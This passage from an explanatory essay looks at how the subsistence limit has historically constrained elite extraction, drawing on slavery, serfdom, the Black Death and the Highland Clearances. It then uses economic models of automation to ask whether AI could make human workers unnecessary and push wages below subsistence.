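The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with four independent estimates. Haiti had no direct estimate of the top 1%, so Irarrázaval derived one by assuming the same relationship between the top 10% and the top 1% as in Jamaica. Haiti's result therefore depends partly on Jamaica's data. The figure for Brazil likewise assumes the relationship found in Chile.

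Another weakness of the test is that its subsistence line may be too low. Irarrázaval's $600 matches the cost of basic needs in the poorest countries today, but field slaves did exhausting work. If they needed much more than that, the true maximum for extraction was lower and the planters may have exceeded it. The test is therefore better evidence that slave societies were close to the limit than that none exceeded it.

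The same method can reverse the ranking of ordinary societies. Of Chile in 1860, England in 1867 and Kenya in 1917, the top 1% had the largest share of income in England and the smallest in Kenya. But Kenya was the closest to its maximum because it was so poor.

Something similar happened inside the United States. In 1935, the richest tenth received a smaller share of income in Mississippi and South Carolina, the states with the highest proportion of slaves in 1860, than in any other state. By that measure they look like the most equal states in the country, even though segregation kept most Black residents out of good schools and jobs. Once Irarrázaval subtracts each state's cost of subsistence, the surplus is far more concentrated in former slave states than in states such as New York. This is true despite the South's lower living costs, because incomes there were lower by even more.

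### Two centuries of falling extraction

Subsistence took up 65% of the world's income in 1820 and 11% in 2022, according to Irarrázaval. In poor countries, it still takes up about half of income.

Elites have held their position in ordinary income shares, and the World Inequality Lab (2025) describes extreme income inequality as persistent over the last two centuries. But in Irarrázaval's series, the top 1%'s share of the surplus fell from 40% to 21%, with most of the fall coming after 1920, when the share was still 37%.

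The 40% figure for 1820 deserves some caution. If subsistence took 65% of income and the top 1% received 18%, as the world averages indicate, the top 1% received about 50% of the surplus, not 40%. The published series averages across countries, which may explain the difference. On either figure, the share at least roughly halved.

The top 1% kept the same share of income, so the fall comes entirely from growth in the surplus. The fall is still meaningful, because growth created a large amount of income that nobody needed for survival, and the top 1% could in principle have taken nearly all of it. Most of it went to other people instead. The middle 40%, the people between the poorest half and the richest tenth, gained the most between 1880 and 1980. The poorest half began to gain only after 1920.

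Extraction rose until about 1880, as European countries industrialized and took colonies in Africa and Asia, then fell, and has partly recovered since the 1980s. The fall starts in 1880 if the subsistence line varies with costs in each country and year, but in 1860 if the line is fixed. Subsistence became more expensive between those dates because more people lived in cities, where housing cost more and they could not grow their own food.

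### What held extraction down in rich countries?

If the United States in 2000 had had an extraction ratio of 77%, the pre-industrial average, instead of 40%, its Gini would have been about 76%, higher than that of any of the 28 historical societies. Everyone could still have had a subsistence income, even if the subsistence line were several times higher than $300.

The limit had therefore stopped constraining elites in rich countries long before AI could do anyone's job. It also doesn't explain why extraction differs between modern countries. Sweden and South Africa had similar maximums in 2000, 98% and 93%, but Sweden's extraction ratio was 28% and South Africa's was 62%.

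Extraction has declined since pre-industrial times mostly because the maximum possible Gini rose, not because inequality fell. The average Gini fell only from 45.7% in the 28 pre-industrial societies to 41.1% in the modern countries on the same territory, while the average extraction ratio fell from 77% to 44%. In India, where inequality fell more, the maximum Gini rose from 51% to 84% between 1947 and 2004 and the actual Gini fell from 50% to 33%, which reduced the extraction ratio from 97% to 39%.

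Irarrázaval connects the worldwide decline with democracy, labor rights and the end of colonial rule. The timing fits much of the twentieth century, but the data don't separate these causes from one another or from the growing value of workers' skills. Exenberger proposes a more general limit in *The Logic of Inequality Extraction*, arguing that a society cannot sustain more inequality than its members find acceptable, and that they stop accepting it well before anyone starves.

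Democracy cannot be the whole explanation. England's extraction ratio was 57% in 1688, when very few people could vote and nothing like a modern welfare state existed. Its elite could have taken much more without pushing anyone below subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues concluded in 2008 that something must have restrained elites long before universal suffrage, but they left open what it was.

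## Why the limit held: survival, work and replacement

An elite that starves its workers loses the income they produce. That is the usual explanation for why extraction seldom went beyond the subsistence limit, and it has four steps:

1. People who stay below the subsistence minimum die or become too weak to work.
2. Output needs living workers.
3. The elite lives on that output.
4. An elite that wants its income to continue therefore leaves its workers at least the subsistence minimum.

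AI doesn't change the biological fact that people die without food. But whether output needs workers depends on technology, so this is the premise AI could make false.

The argument has gaps even without AI. It gives an elite a reason to feed only the workers it needs and the children who will succeed them. It also assumes that dead workers are expensive to replace, and that whoever decides how much to take will still be there to suffer the loss. A tax collector with a one-year contract, for example, has little reason to leave a village enough food to survive the winter.

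### When replacements were cheap

Suppose the landlord in the valley can buy workers from outside. A worker fed the full 10 sacks a year lasts 20 years, while one fed 7 sacks does the same work but dies after 8 years. If a replacement costs 30 sacks, the average yearly cost of a worker, including replacement, is 11.5 sacks on the full ration and 10.75 on the short one, so slow starvation is cheaper. The full ration becomes cheaper only when a replacement costs more than 40 sacks. A landlord who buys adults also saves the food that children eat before they can work.

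Caribbean sugar planters faced a version of this choice and discussed it openly. The table gives rounded estimates that historians drew from shipping records, slave registers and censuses.

| Place | Africans landed by slave ships | Enslaved population |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | About 1,000,000 | About 310,000 in 1834 |
| Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) | About 800,000 | Nearly 500,000 around 1790 |
| Mainland North America | About 400,000 | About 4,000,000 in 1860 |

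Jamaica lost far more people than were shipped on to other colonies or gained their freedom. Deaths exceeded births on the sugar islands for generations, and planters made up the difference with new captives. They could work people to death and still have a workforce because families in Africa had raised the replacements.

This complicates Irarrázaval's conclusion that planters in Jamaica and Haiti respected the subsistence limit. An income estimate for one year doesn't show whether people lived long enough to raise children. If an island needed constant imports of people, planters were not leaving them enough to sustain the population, even if the estimate for a given year was above subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues likewise list exhaustion from forced and underpaid labor among the possible causes of death in Mughal India and Nueva España, the two societies with ratios clearly above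 100%.

The figures don't prove that planters deliberately starved anyone. Disease killed many people, and sugar was unusually brutal work. Even in the United States, where the slave population as a whole grew quickly, deaths exceeded births in Louisiana's sugar districts.

Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade is a better test, because planters could no longer buy cheap replacements from abroad. They now had much more reason to keep workers alive, and Jamaican law already offered rewards for births. These incentives didn't stop the island's enslaved population from falling, from about 346,000 in 1817 to 310,000 in 1834. It fell partly because the last captives to arrive were growing old.

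### When landowners wanted the land without the people

Landowners can also need less labor because they find a better use for their land. In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Domar (1969) suggests that a shift from crops to sheep may have made serfdom less profitable in medieval England by creating a surplus of workers.

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many tenants to make way for sheep between the late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, in what became known as the Highland Clearances. The Sutherland estate carried out some of the largest evictions, mostly between 1807 and 1821. It removed an estimated 6,000 to 15,000 people, in a county of under 24,000.

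Most of them did not die. The county had about 23,600 people in 1811 and 23,800 in 1821. The estate moved families from the inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where it expected them to fish or find other work. Landlords elsewhere in the Highlands wanted coastal tenants to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed whose ash was used to make soap and glass. While kelp was profitable, these landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, many landlords paid for tenants to leave for Canada or Australia, sometimes under threat of eviction.

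The landlords held on to tenants while they needed them and removed them when they didn't, much as the four-step argument implies. The tenants lost their homes and farms, and many became very poor, but the landlords did not kill them. They had somewhere to go because factories, towns and colonies still needed workers, so the Clearances don't show what happens to people whose labor nobody wants anywhere.

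Indigenous peoples in settler colonies had fewer places to go. California's Native population fell from roughly 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 in 1870, as settlers arrived for gold and land. Disease, hunger and displacement caused most of the deaths, but settlers, militias and soldiers also killed many thousands, and governments paid for some of the campaigns against them.

Some settlers profited from Native workers. An 1850 state law let settlers force Native Californians into indentured work, and ranchers used it. Other settlers wanted only the land, and they killed Native people or drove them away. The ranchers' interest in a workforce did not restrain settlers who had no share in it.

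Cattle stations in northern Australia depended much more on Aboriginal workers, and their owners supported whole communities with rations in return. In 1966 a tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should get equal pay from the end of 1968. Helicopters and trucks were also taking over part of the work. Many owners dismissed their stockmen and made the families leave. By then the government paid welfare benefits, so these families could still eat, but they had lost their work and often their access to ancestral land.

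Deaths and expulsions don't necessarily raise an extraction ratio, because the ratio covers only the people who remain in the economy. Much of the land that let workers in settler colonies escape extraction was already inhabited when the settlers arrived.

### What it was worth to be hard to replace

The Caribbean, the Highlands and California differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of being needed. The Black Death, which killed about 40% of Europe's population from 1347, allows a more systematic comparison. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reviews the evidence on the plague's effects, including the persecution of Jews, whom Christians blamed for spreading it. At least 363 cities had a Jewish community before the plague, and persecutors killed or expelled about half of these communities.

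Jedwab and colleagues compared 124 cities and found that persecution of Jews was less likely where the plague killed more people. They argue that this was because skilled survivors became more valuable. Jews were far more literate than Christians and often worked as merchants, doctors or moneylenders. The protective effect was 50% stronger in cities where Jews lent money and disappeared where other moneylenders operated nearby.

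Being useful did not guarantee safety. Protection was weaker near places where Christians had accused Jews of ritual murder, and in cities that the plague reached around Christmas or Easter. Cities that persecuted their Jewish communities then grew 30% more slowly per century than cities that protected them, so persecution probably harmed their economies.

Violence was also worse in bishoprics and self-governing cities than in lands under the emperor or a major prince. According to the review, where several authorities competed for power, none had enough at stake to protect the community. These findings concern attacks on a minority rather than an elite taking surplus from the majority. But they are rare statistical evidence that people were safer when others could not easily do their work.

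### What happened when workers were scarce

The plague made ordinary workers harder to replace as well. With 40% of the population dead, there was about two-thirds more land per survivor, and landowners had to compete for tenants and laborers. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. In England, real wages fell by about 20% at first, as markets broke down and prices jumped, then rose until the mid-fifteenth century. In Spain, which already had plenty of land and few people, wages and average income fell for the rest of the fourteenth century.

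Landowners and governments tried to stop wages from rising. England capped them in 1349. Jedwab and colleagues judge that the cap worked well during the 1350s but less well afterward. Florence let urban wages rise but not rural ones, and fined people who left their farms to look for work.

In much of western Europe, competition for workers eventually pushed wages up. In the few areas the data cover, mostly in Italy, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% by 1450. Workers probably gained less than the wage figures suggest, because they could not find work at those wages every day.

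Elsewhere the same shortage led to more coercion. In *Beyond technology and wages*, Scheidel (2021) describes how landlords in central and eastern Europe colluded to restrict workers' movement. Egypt's Mamluk rulers used violence to keep peasants paying their old rents. In sixteenth-century Mexico, Spanish colonizers suppressed workers' bargaining power while epidemics destroyed the population, and real wages rose sharply once they relaxed these controls in the next century.

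Domar's hypothesis explains why landowners are tempted to use force when labor is scarce. Where good land is free, laborers will not work for less than they could earn on their own farms. An employer who pays them that much has nothing left over, so landowners who don't work can live off their estates only if peasants cannot leave. Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but not all three.

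Russia is his main example. Its peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state needed a large army, reportedly more than 300,000 men under Ivan the Terrible, and gave land to the men who served. But the land yielded nothing without peasants, who were moving to newly conquered territory in the east and southeast. The government gradually took away their right to move, which let landlords take most or all of what their serfs produced above subsistence.

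Serfdom can also end without making anyone better off. If the population grows until wages fall to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a serf, so owning people becomes pointless. The serfs then become free, as Domar puts it, "provided they stay poor".

Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom did not return in England after the Black Death. He suspected that the landowners were too divided to restore it, since those who had lost the most tenants would have wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarizes a rival view, held by the economic historians Michael Postan, Douglass North and Robert Thomas, that labor scarcity itself weakened serfdom because peasants could move to vacant farms.

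Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, combine the two views in one model. An employer offers a worker a job and also spends money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal costly, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. If ū is what the worker could get elsewhere and g is the harm that the employer would inflict on a worker who refused, the worker accepts any offer worth at least:

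ū − g

A worker will accept an offer worth 7 sacks if their best alternative is worth 12 and refusing would bring them harm equivalent to losing 5.

Labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. With fewer workers, output falls and its price rises, so effort becomes more valuable to the employer. Getting more effort normally means paying more in rewards for good results, and coercion lets the employer avoid some of those payments, so a higher price encourages coercion. But scarcity also improves what workers could get elsewhere. Workers with better alternatives end up exerting less effort in the coercive job, which makes coercing them less worthwhile. Coercion therefore increases only if scarcity raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of workers' alternatives.

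Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why eastern and western Europe diverged. Depopulation in the east probably did more to raise the price of farm goods than to improve peasants' alternatives, while serfs in the west could escape to cities.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie used the same framework to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Scarcer labor meant more coercion on balance, as Domar expected, but the effect weakened as land per worker rose. Because all the villages belonged to one serf society, the study can explain why serfdom was harsher in some places than in others, but not why it ended in England.

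The model sets no floor on wages above zero, so the worker's protection is having an alternative, such as a farm or a job in a city. An employer with no use for a worker's effort would have no reason to pay for guns, but also no reason to offer a job, so the worker would have only the alternative to live on. This helps explain why losing their land was so disastrous for Native Californians. It also means that an elite's need for workers does more to keep them alive than to make them free or well paid.

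### The higher floor of industrial economies

A nurse or an engineer needs years of schooling, good health and some willingness to do the job well, and employers can't easily get these by force. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers invest too little in skills useful to their current employer, because more productive workers face more coercion. They therefore expect coercion mainly in low-skill work that depends on effort. Ancient Rome doesn't fit this expectation perfectly, since Scheidel notes that slave owners there preferred to train their own slaves, which put free workers at a disadvantage.

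A purely selfish elite may therefore leave workers more than subsistence. Suppose each worker in the valley produces 20 sacks and receives 10. If the landlord raises the worker's share to 15 sacks, and the extra 5 pay for schooling and better health that raise output to 30, the landlord's income per worker rises from 10 sacks to 15. The landlord gains from further increases as long as each extra sack given to a worker raises output by more than one sack.

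The landlord takes half of the output before and after the change. Subsistence alone would now permit two-thirds, but taking that much would mean giving up the schooling and health that made the extra output possible. The real maximum is therefore below the inequality possibility frontier.

Scheidel made this argument about whole countries in an appendix to *The Great Leveler* (2017), his history of inequality. As Hoyer (2018) explains in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, a review of the book, Scheidel distinguishes there between the minimum people physically need, the minimum their society accepts and the minimum a complex modern economy requires.

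Scheidel thinks the United States could not have produced the $53,000 a person that it did at the time if it had been as unequal as bare subsistence or a social minimum would allow. Too few people could have acquired the skills such an economy needs, or bought what it produces.

He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the true maximum Gini is 0.6, Namibia's level in 2010. The American Gini of about 0.38 would then mean an extraction ratio of 63% instead of roughly 40%. If the maximum were 0.5, the ratio would be 76%, about the same as the pre-industrial average.

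On this view, much of the apparent fall in extraction since pre-industrial times comes from measuring rich countries against the wrong limit. The values 0.6 and 0.5 are illustrative, however, and Scheidel asks economists to work out the real figure. He also excludes oil states, which can be rich and very unequal. That exclusion matters here because oil income needs few workers.

Fisher-Post, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Equality and Development*, provide some broader support. Using data from all world regions since 1800, they find a strong positive long-run association between equality and development. This is what one would expect if rich economies need a broadly educated and healthy population, but also if growth gave workers more political power or if richer countries could afford more schools and hospitals.

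The need for skills protects workers less securely than the need to keep them alive does. If machines did the valley's skilled work but people were still needed for heavy labor, the landlord would have no economic reason to pay for schooling. Workers' incomes could then fall from 15 sacks back toward 10 without anyone starving or the landlord losing income.

### Other reasons to feed people

Elites have also fed people out of religious duty, custom and fear, and because they needed soldiers. If these were the main reasons, the limit might survive even when elites no longer need workers.

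Irarrázaval cites the economic historian Guido Alfani's work as evidence that elites typically helped the wider population during famines, wars and plagues, for example through exceptional transfers, to prevent both deaths and revolts. The motives are hard to separate, since a landlord who feeds a starving village both keeps a workforce and avoids a riot.

Help for people who would never work again is better evidence of other motives. From 1601, English law required parishes to support people too old or ill to work. By around 1800, poor relief of all kinds cost roughly 2% of national income. Islam makes giving to the poor a religious duty, and medieval Christians founded hospitals and almshouses. This help was often meager, but it is hard to explain as a way to maintain a workforce.

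The need for soldiers is closer to the need for workers. Scheidel argues that mass military service helped keep wages high in classical Greece and the Roman Republic, though the high wages also encouraged the rich to buy slaves. Union membership in Britain and the United States soared after both world wars, which had mobilized men as workers as well as soldiers. This protection also depends on technology, since rulers whose armies need fewer people have less reason to keep their people healthy and loyal.

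The potato blight of the 1840s struck Ireland and the Scottish Highlands, where many landlords had more tenants than they wanted. In the Highlands, charities and landlords, under pressure from the government, fed people through the worst years, and relatively few starved. In Ireland, about a million of the more than eight million people died.

Scale explains part of the difference, because the Highland famine threatened perhaps 200,000 people and the Irish one threatened millions. But Britain could have afforded to do more. It spent about £10 million on relief in Ireland, half of what it had paid slave owners in compensation a decade earlier. Many officials believed generous relief would discourage work and delay the reform of Irish farming.

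## Can AI make workers unnecessary?

In nearly all the historical cases, somebody still needed workers somewhere. AI might end this need altogether, but people who say it could make workers unnecessary mean different things. They may mean that labor's share of income will fall, that wages will fall below subsistence, or that human work will add nothing to what machines produce. The first can happen without the second, and the second without the third.

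### A smaller share of a larger income

A worker who goes from 60% of a harvest of 100 sacks to 40% of a harvest of 200 has a smaller share but 20 more sacks. Autor and Kausik (2026) show in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is realistic. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. When labor's share is above that level, automation raises wages even as it lowers the share. They estimate that labor's share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and that its decline accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

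Results like this depend on how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines get cheaper. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages but shrinks labor's share of income at every degree of substitution the paper treats as realistic. Wages fall in the model only if AI is a closer substitute for people than existing estimates suggest. Albrecht also notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that, by most estimates, firms do not easily substitute capital for labor.

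But these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work, so they are a poor guide to full automation. Albrecht was replying to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which argues that full automation would probably make inequality keep increasing in favor of capital owners.

Inequality could grow even if nobody's wage fell. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit. It cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. A shift of income from wages to capital therefore favors a much smaller group.

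### Machines on fixed land

Whether wages fall depends heavily on what else is scarce. Suppose the valley has several landowners who compete for workers, instead of one who takes everything. Each worker then earns what their work adds to the harvest. The harvest follows this formula:

output = land^0.3 × (humans + machines)^0.7

Adding humans and machines together means that a machine can do exactly what a person does. The exponents give 30% of the harvest to landowners and 70% to labor, whether human or mechanical. Suppose the land, the 99 workers together, and the old harvest of 2,000 sacks each count as one unit. Adding 99 units of machines makes labor 100 times as plentiful, and the harvest rises about 25-fold, because 100^0.7 is about 25. But the harvest per unit of labor falls to about a quarter, and the wage falls with it.

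| | People only | With machines, land fixed | With machines, land also 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2,000 sacks | 50,200 sacks | 200,000 sacks |
| Wage per worker | 14.1 sacks | 3.6 sacks | 14.1 sacks |
| Workers' share of the harvest | 70% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Landowners' income | 600 sacks | 15,100 sacks | 60,000 sacks |
| Machine owners' income | 0 | 34,800 sacks | 138,600 sacks |

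With fixed land, the valley produces about 50 times the grain its workers need to survive, but their wages buy only about a third of what they need. The wage drops below the 10-sack minimum once there are a little more than two machines per worker. If the land grew along with the machines, workers would earn as much as before. Their share of the harvest is 0.7% in both cases, so you can't tell from the share alone whether they can live on their wages.

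In the worse case, human work still adds to the harvest, which would be about 350 sacks smaller without the 99 workers. But feeding them takes 990 sacks, so landowners who cared only about grain would be better off without them. An elite loses its economic reason to keep workers alive once they add less than it takes to feed them, which can happen long before their work becomes worthless.

Human work would add nothing only if people hindered production. A worker might, for example, take up space that a machine could use, or make mistakes that destroy more value than the work adds.

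Nobody can live for long on 3.6 sacks, so the wage in the table may not exist in practice. Korinek and Stiglitz explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that employers would not hire at such a wage, because they would know their workers could not eat enough to stay productive. Workers would be unemployed unless someone else provided the missing food.

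### Can everything else keep up?

Korinek and Stiglitz analyze the general version of the valley, in which machines substitute perfectly for people. In the short run, workers lose as much as the owners of the other inputs gain. Suppose the valley adds a machine that does the work of one person. The machine adds about 14.1 sacks to the harvest, and its owner earns roughly that amount. It also makes labor slightly less scarce, so the 99 workers together lose about 4.2 sacks in wages and the landowners gain about 4.2 in rent.

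In the long run, the result depends on whether people can produce more of the other inputs. If the scarce input is factories or tools, high returns attract investment until each worker has as much equipment as before. In the simplest case, the wage returns to its original level, although labor's share of income approaches zero. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the adjustment might take decades, and wages would typically be lower in the meantime.

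If the scarce input is land or another natural resource, investment can't restore the wage. Real wages fall, and the owners of the resource receive the gains. Workers can also become worse off even if their pay doesn't fall. For example, rich owners may outbid them for homes near the center of a city, leaving them with a longer commute.

Matthew Barnett relies on the same logic in his Epoch AI piece on wages below subsistence. Chips are easier to multiply than many other kinds of capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. AI workers could therefore multiply faster than the equipment they need, which would push down the wages of everyone who competes with them.

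Barnett concedes that this version is too simple, because AI could also build infrastructure and invent better technology. In the valley with fixed land, technology that made land and labor four times as productive would restore the old wage. He thinks such progress could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the limits.

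At that point, subsistence would no longer set a floor under wages. When people are the only workers, wages below subsistence eventually rise, because workers die and labor becomes scarcer. In an economy with AI, employers can replace the workers who die with machines, so wages don't recover. The wage can then fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

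Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He says these are guesses, and the two halves of his argument don't support them equally. The physical limits on technology may be very far away, but the 20-year figure depends mostly on whether AI workers multiply much faster than everything else, which nobody has reliably estimated.

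### When automation outruns investment

Machines will probably not learn every task at once. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks that take different amounts of computation to automate. As computers improve, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

This dependence helps workers at first. Capital takes over the easy tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work becomes more valuable because there is so much capital to complement it. But as machines take over more tasks, the available capital has to cover more of them, while the same number of people crowd into fewer. People stop being scarcer than capital when

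share of tasks that machines can do = K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labor, in units that are equally productive. With ten times as much capital as labor, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, even though machines still can't do the last 9%. The wage collapse doesn't have to wait for full automation.

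More investment raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Spread of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
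| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse in this model without falling below subsistence. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40, and full automation reduces it to 0.50, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Average American income in 2000 was 78 times the subsistence minimum, so most Americans could survive such a fall, even if it badly damaged their lives. In a country where subsistence takes up half of income, the same fall would leave the average worker without enough to live on.

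Fixed resources make the outcome worse here too. With the same parameters, the wage would end at 0.14 instead of 0.50. Even under business as usual, if a fixed resource such as minerals received 10% of income, wages would peak after about ten years, and people would stop being scarcer than capital after about 25.

These averages can also hide large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary in their model, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers' labor loses much of its value.

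### What would work be worth after full automation?

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. He concludes that machines would eventually do all bottleneck work but might leave some supplementary work to people.

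Human work would still have value, because it would save computing power that the economy could use for something else. If replacing an accountant takes $30,000 worth of computing a year, an employer will pay an accountant at most $30,000. As the economy adds computers, total income keeps growing but the accountant's pay doesn't.

Labor's share therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that civilization might eventually reach 10^54. Several billion brains would then perform less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total operations.

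Fortune (2026) framed Restrepo's conclusion as a finding that most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Restrepo argues that some jobs would not be automated because so many people could do them that wages would be too low to justify using a computer.

Restrepo nevertheless expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh expect them to collapse. Much of this disagreement seems to come from the wages each model starts from. In both models, workers as a group could ignore the machines and produce for one another, so competition can't leave them with less in total than they would have without machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly what a worker would earn if there were no machines. But workers today earn much more than that, because the machines they use still need people.

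Workers lose even this protection if the supply of land is fixed. If the valley's workers own no land, they can't leave the landowners and grow grain for one another. Neither Restrepo's main model nor Korinek and Suh's includes land, so the wage floors in both may be too high for a world where land or energy is scarce.

### Comparative advantage and new jobs

Economists often reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. The principle of comparative advantage also goes back to Ricardo. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts in an hour, while a person can write one report or give one haircut. The machine is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to give one haircut, while the person could write only one. So both the person and the machine's owner gain if the person cuts hair and trades haircuts for reports.

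The principle shows that people could have jobs, but not that the jobs would pay enough to live on. An hour of the person's haircutting saves a tenth of an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $200 an hour, the hairdresser can earn at most $20 an hour. If it costs $5, they can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Barnett makes this objection, and it seems decisive against the claim that comparative advantage alone will protect wages.

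The history of farming is a better argument. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farming once employed 80% to 90% of American workers. As machines replaced farm labor, these workers and their descendants found other work, most of it better paid. A farm laborer who had heard about the combine harvester might not have predicted this, and might have expected almost everybody to become poor.

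Displaced farm workers could move to other jobs because the combine harvester couldn't teach school or repair a car. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine abilities people already had. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of old activities such as deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all of these can also do the new job. Farm mechanization is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about full automation.

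Innovation might also slow the decline in wages. Korinek and Stiglitz note that inventors gain less by replacing labor as it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. If land were the main constraint, they would gain more by finding ways to use less land. But this incentive might come too late to stop them from inventing machines that fully replace people.

### Would people pay for a human?

Some customers may want a person to do a job even when a machine could do it just as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If enough of these jobs exist, human labor can stay scarce and wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

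Keeping people above subsistence might not take much spending. In the valley with machines and fixed land, supporting all 99 workers takes 990 sacks, about 2% of the harvest. If the owners spent that much on music, company or personal service from people, every worker could survive even if they added nothing to the harvest. But the owners might not want services from all 99.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch puts a firm limit on automation. He asks whether many people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. The argument is persuasive for doctors, because people mostly want a doctor to cure them, but less so for priests or friends, whose being human may be a large part of what people value.

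### Cheaper food, dearer land

Lower wages would do less harm if AI also made food, clothes and shelter cheaper. Suppose the necessities of life cost $1,200 a year, half of it for labor and half for land and energy. If machines made the labor almost free, a person could survive on a wage of about $600 a year.

But machines need land and energy too. If competition from data centers and robot factories doubled the price of both, subsistence would cost $1,200 again. In Barnett's bleakest scenario, an extreme version of this, demand from machines raises the price of land until people can't earn enough to buy food.

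So the subsistence minimum falls only if AI reduces the labor cost of necessities by more than it raises the cost of the resources they use. Better crops or cheaper solar power would help because they produce more from the same land. The wage in the valley is in grain, so its fall from 14.1 sacks to 3.6 already accounts for the abundance of grain.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI agents are improving quickly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months, so a score from 2025 is a poor guide to what agents can do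 now.

Freelance projects are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of a business, because the client has already decided what to order and can check the result before using it. A high score would therefore show that AI can do many well-defined jobs, but not that a company could run without people. Agents may soon succeed at projects they fail at today, so a low score would be weak evidence that workers will remain necessary.

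Workers' share of American income has fallen over a much longer period. According to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), employees' wages and benefits fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025.

Most of this decline happened before AI could do much office work, and growing profits can lower labor's share of income even if no employer replaces any workers. Employers would also be unlikely to spend about half of the country's income on workers they could easily do without.

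The evidence on jobs is also unclear. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews recent studies and finds them inconclusive. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, discusses employment data by age in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development. It notes that AI models were very limited in 2022 and that higher interest rates, pandemic overhiring and remote work may explain part of the decline in hiring.

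Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Employers blamed AI for about 40% of layoffs in May 2026, up from 4.5% in 2025, though some may have done so because it made them look better than blaming weak sales. Total employment still grew that month.

Even very large job losses would not show that an economy can do without workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) calibrates a model to American data. In the model, AI triples productivity and reduces employment by 23%, with half of the loss coming within five years. That would be a social crisis, but employers would still need more than three-quarters as many workers as before.

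### Work that needs a body

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, without which an economy can't feed or house anyone. An AI system can plan a drainage ditch in seconds, but a person or a machine still has to dig it.

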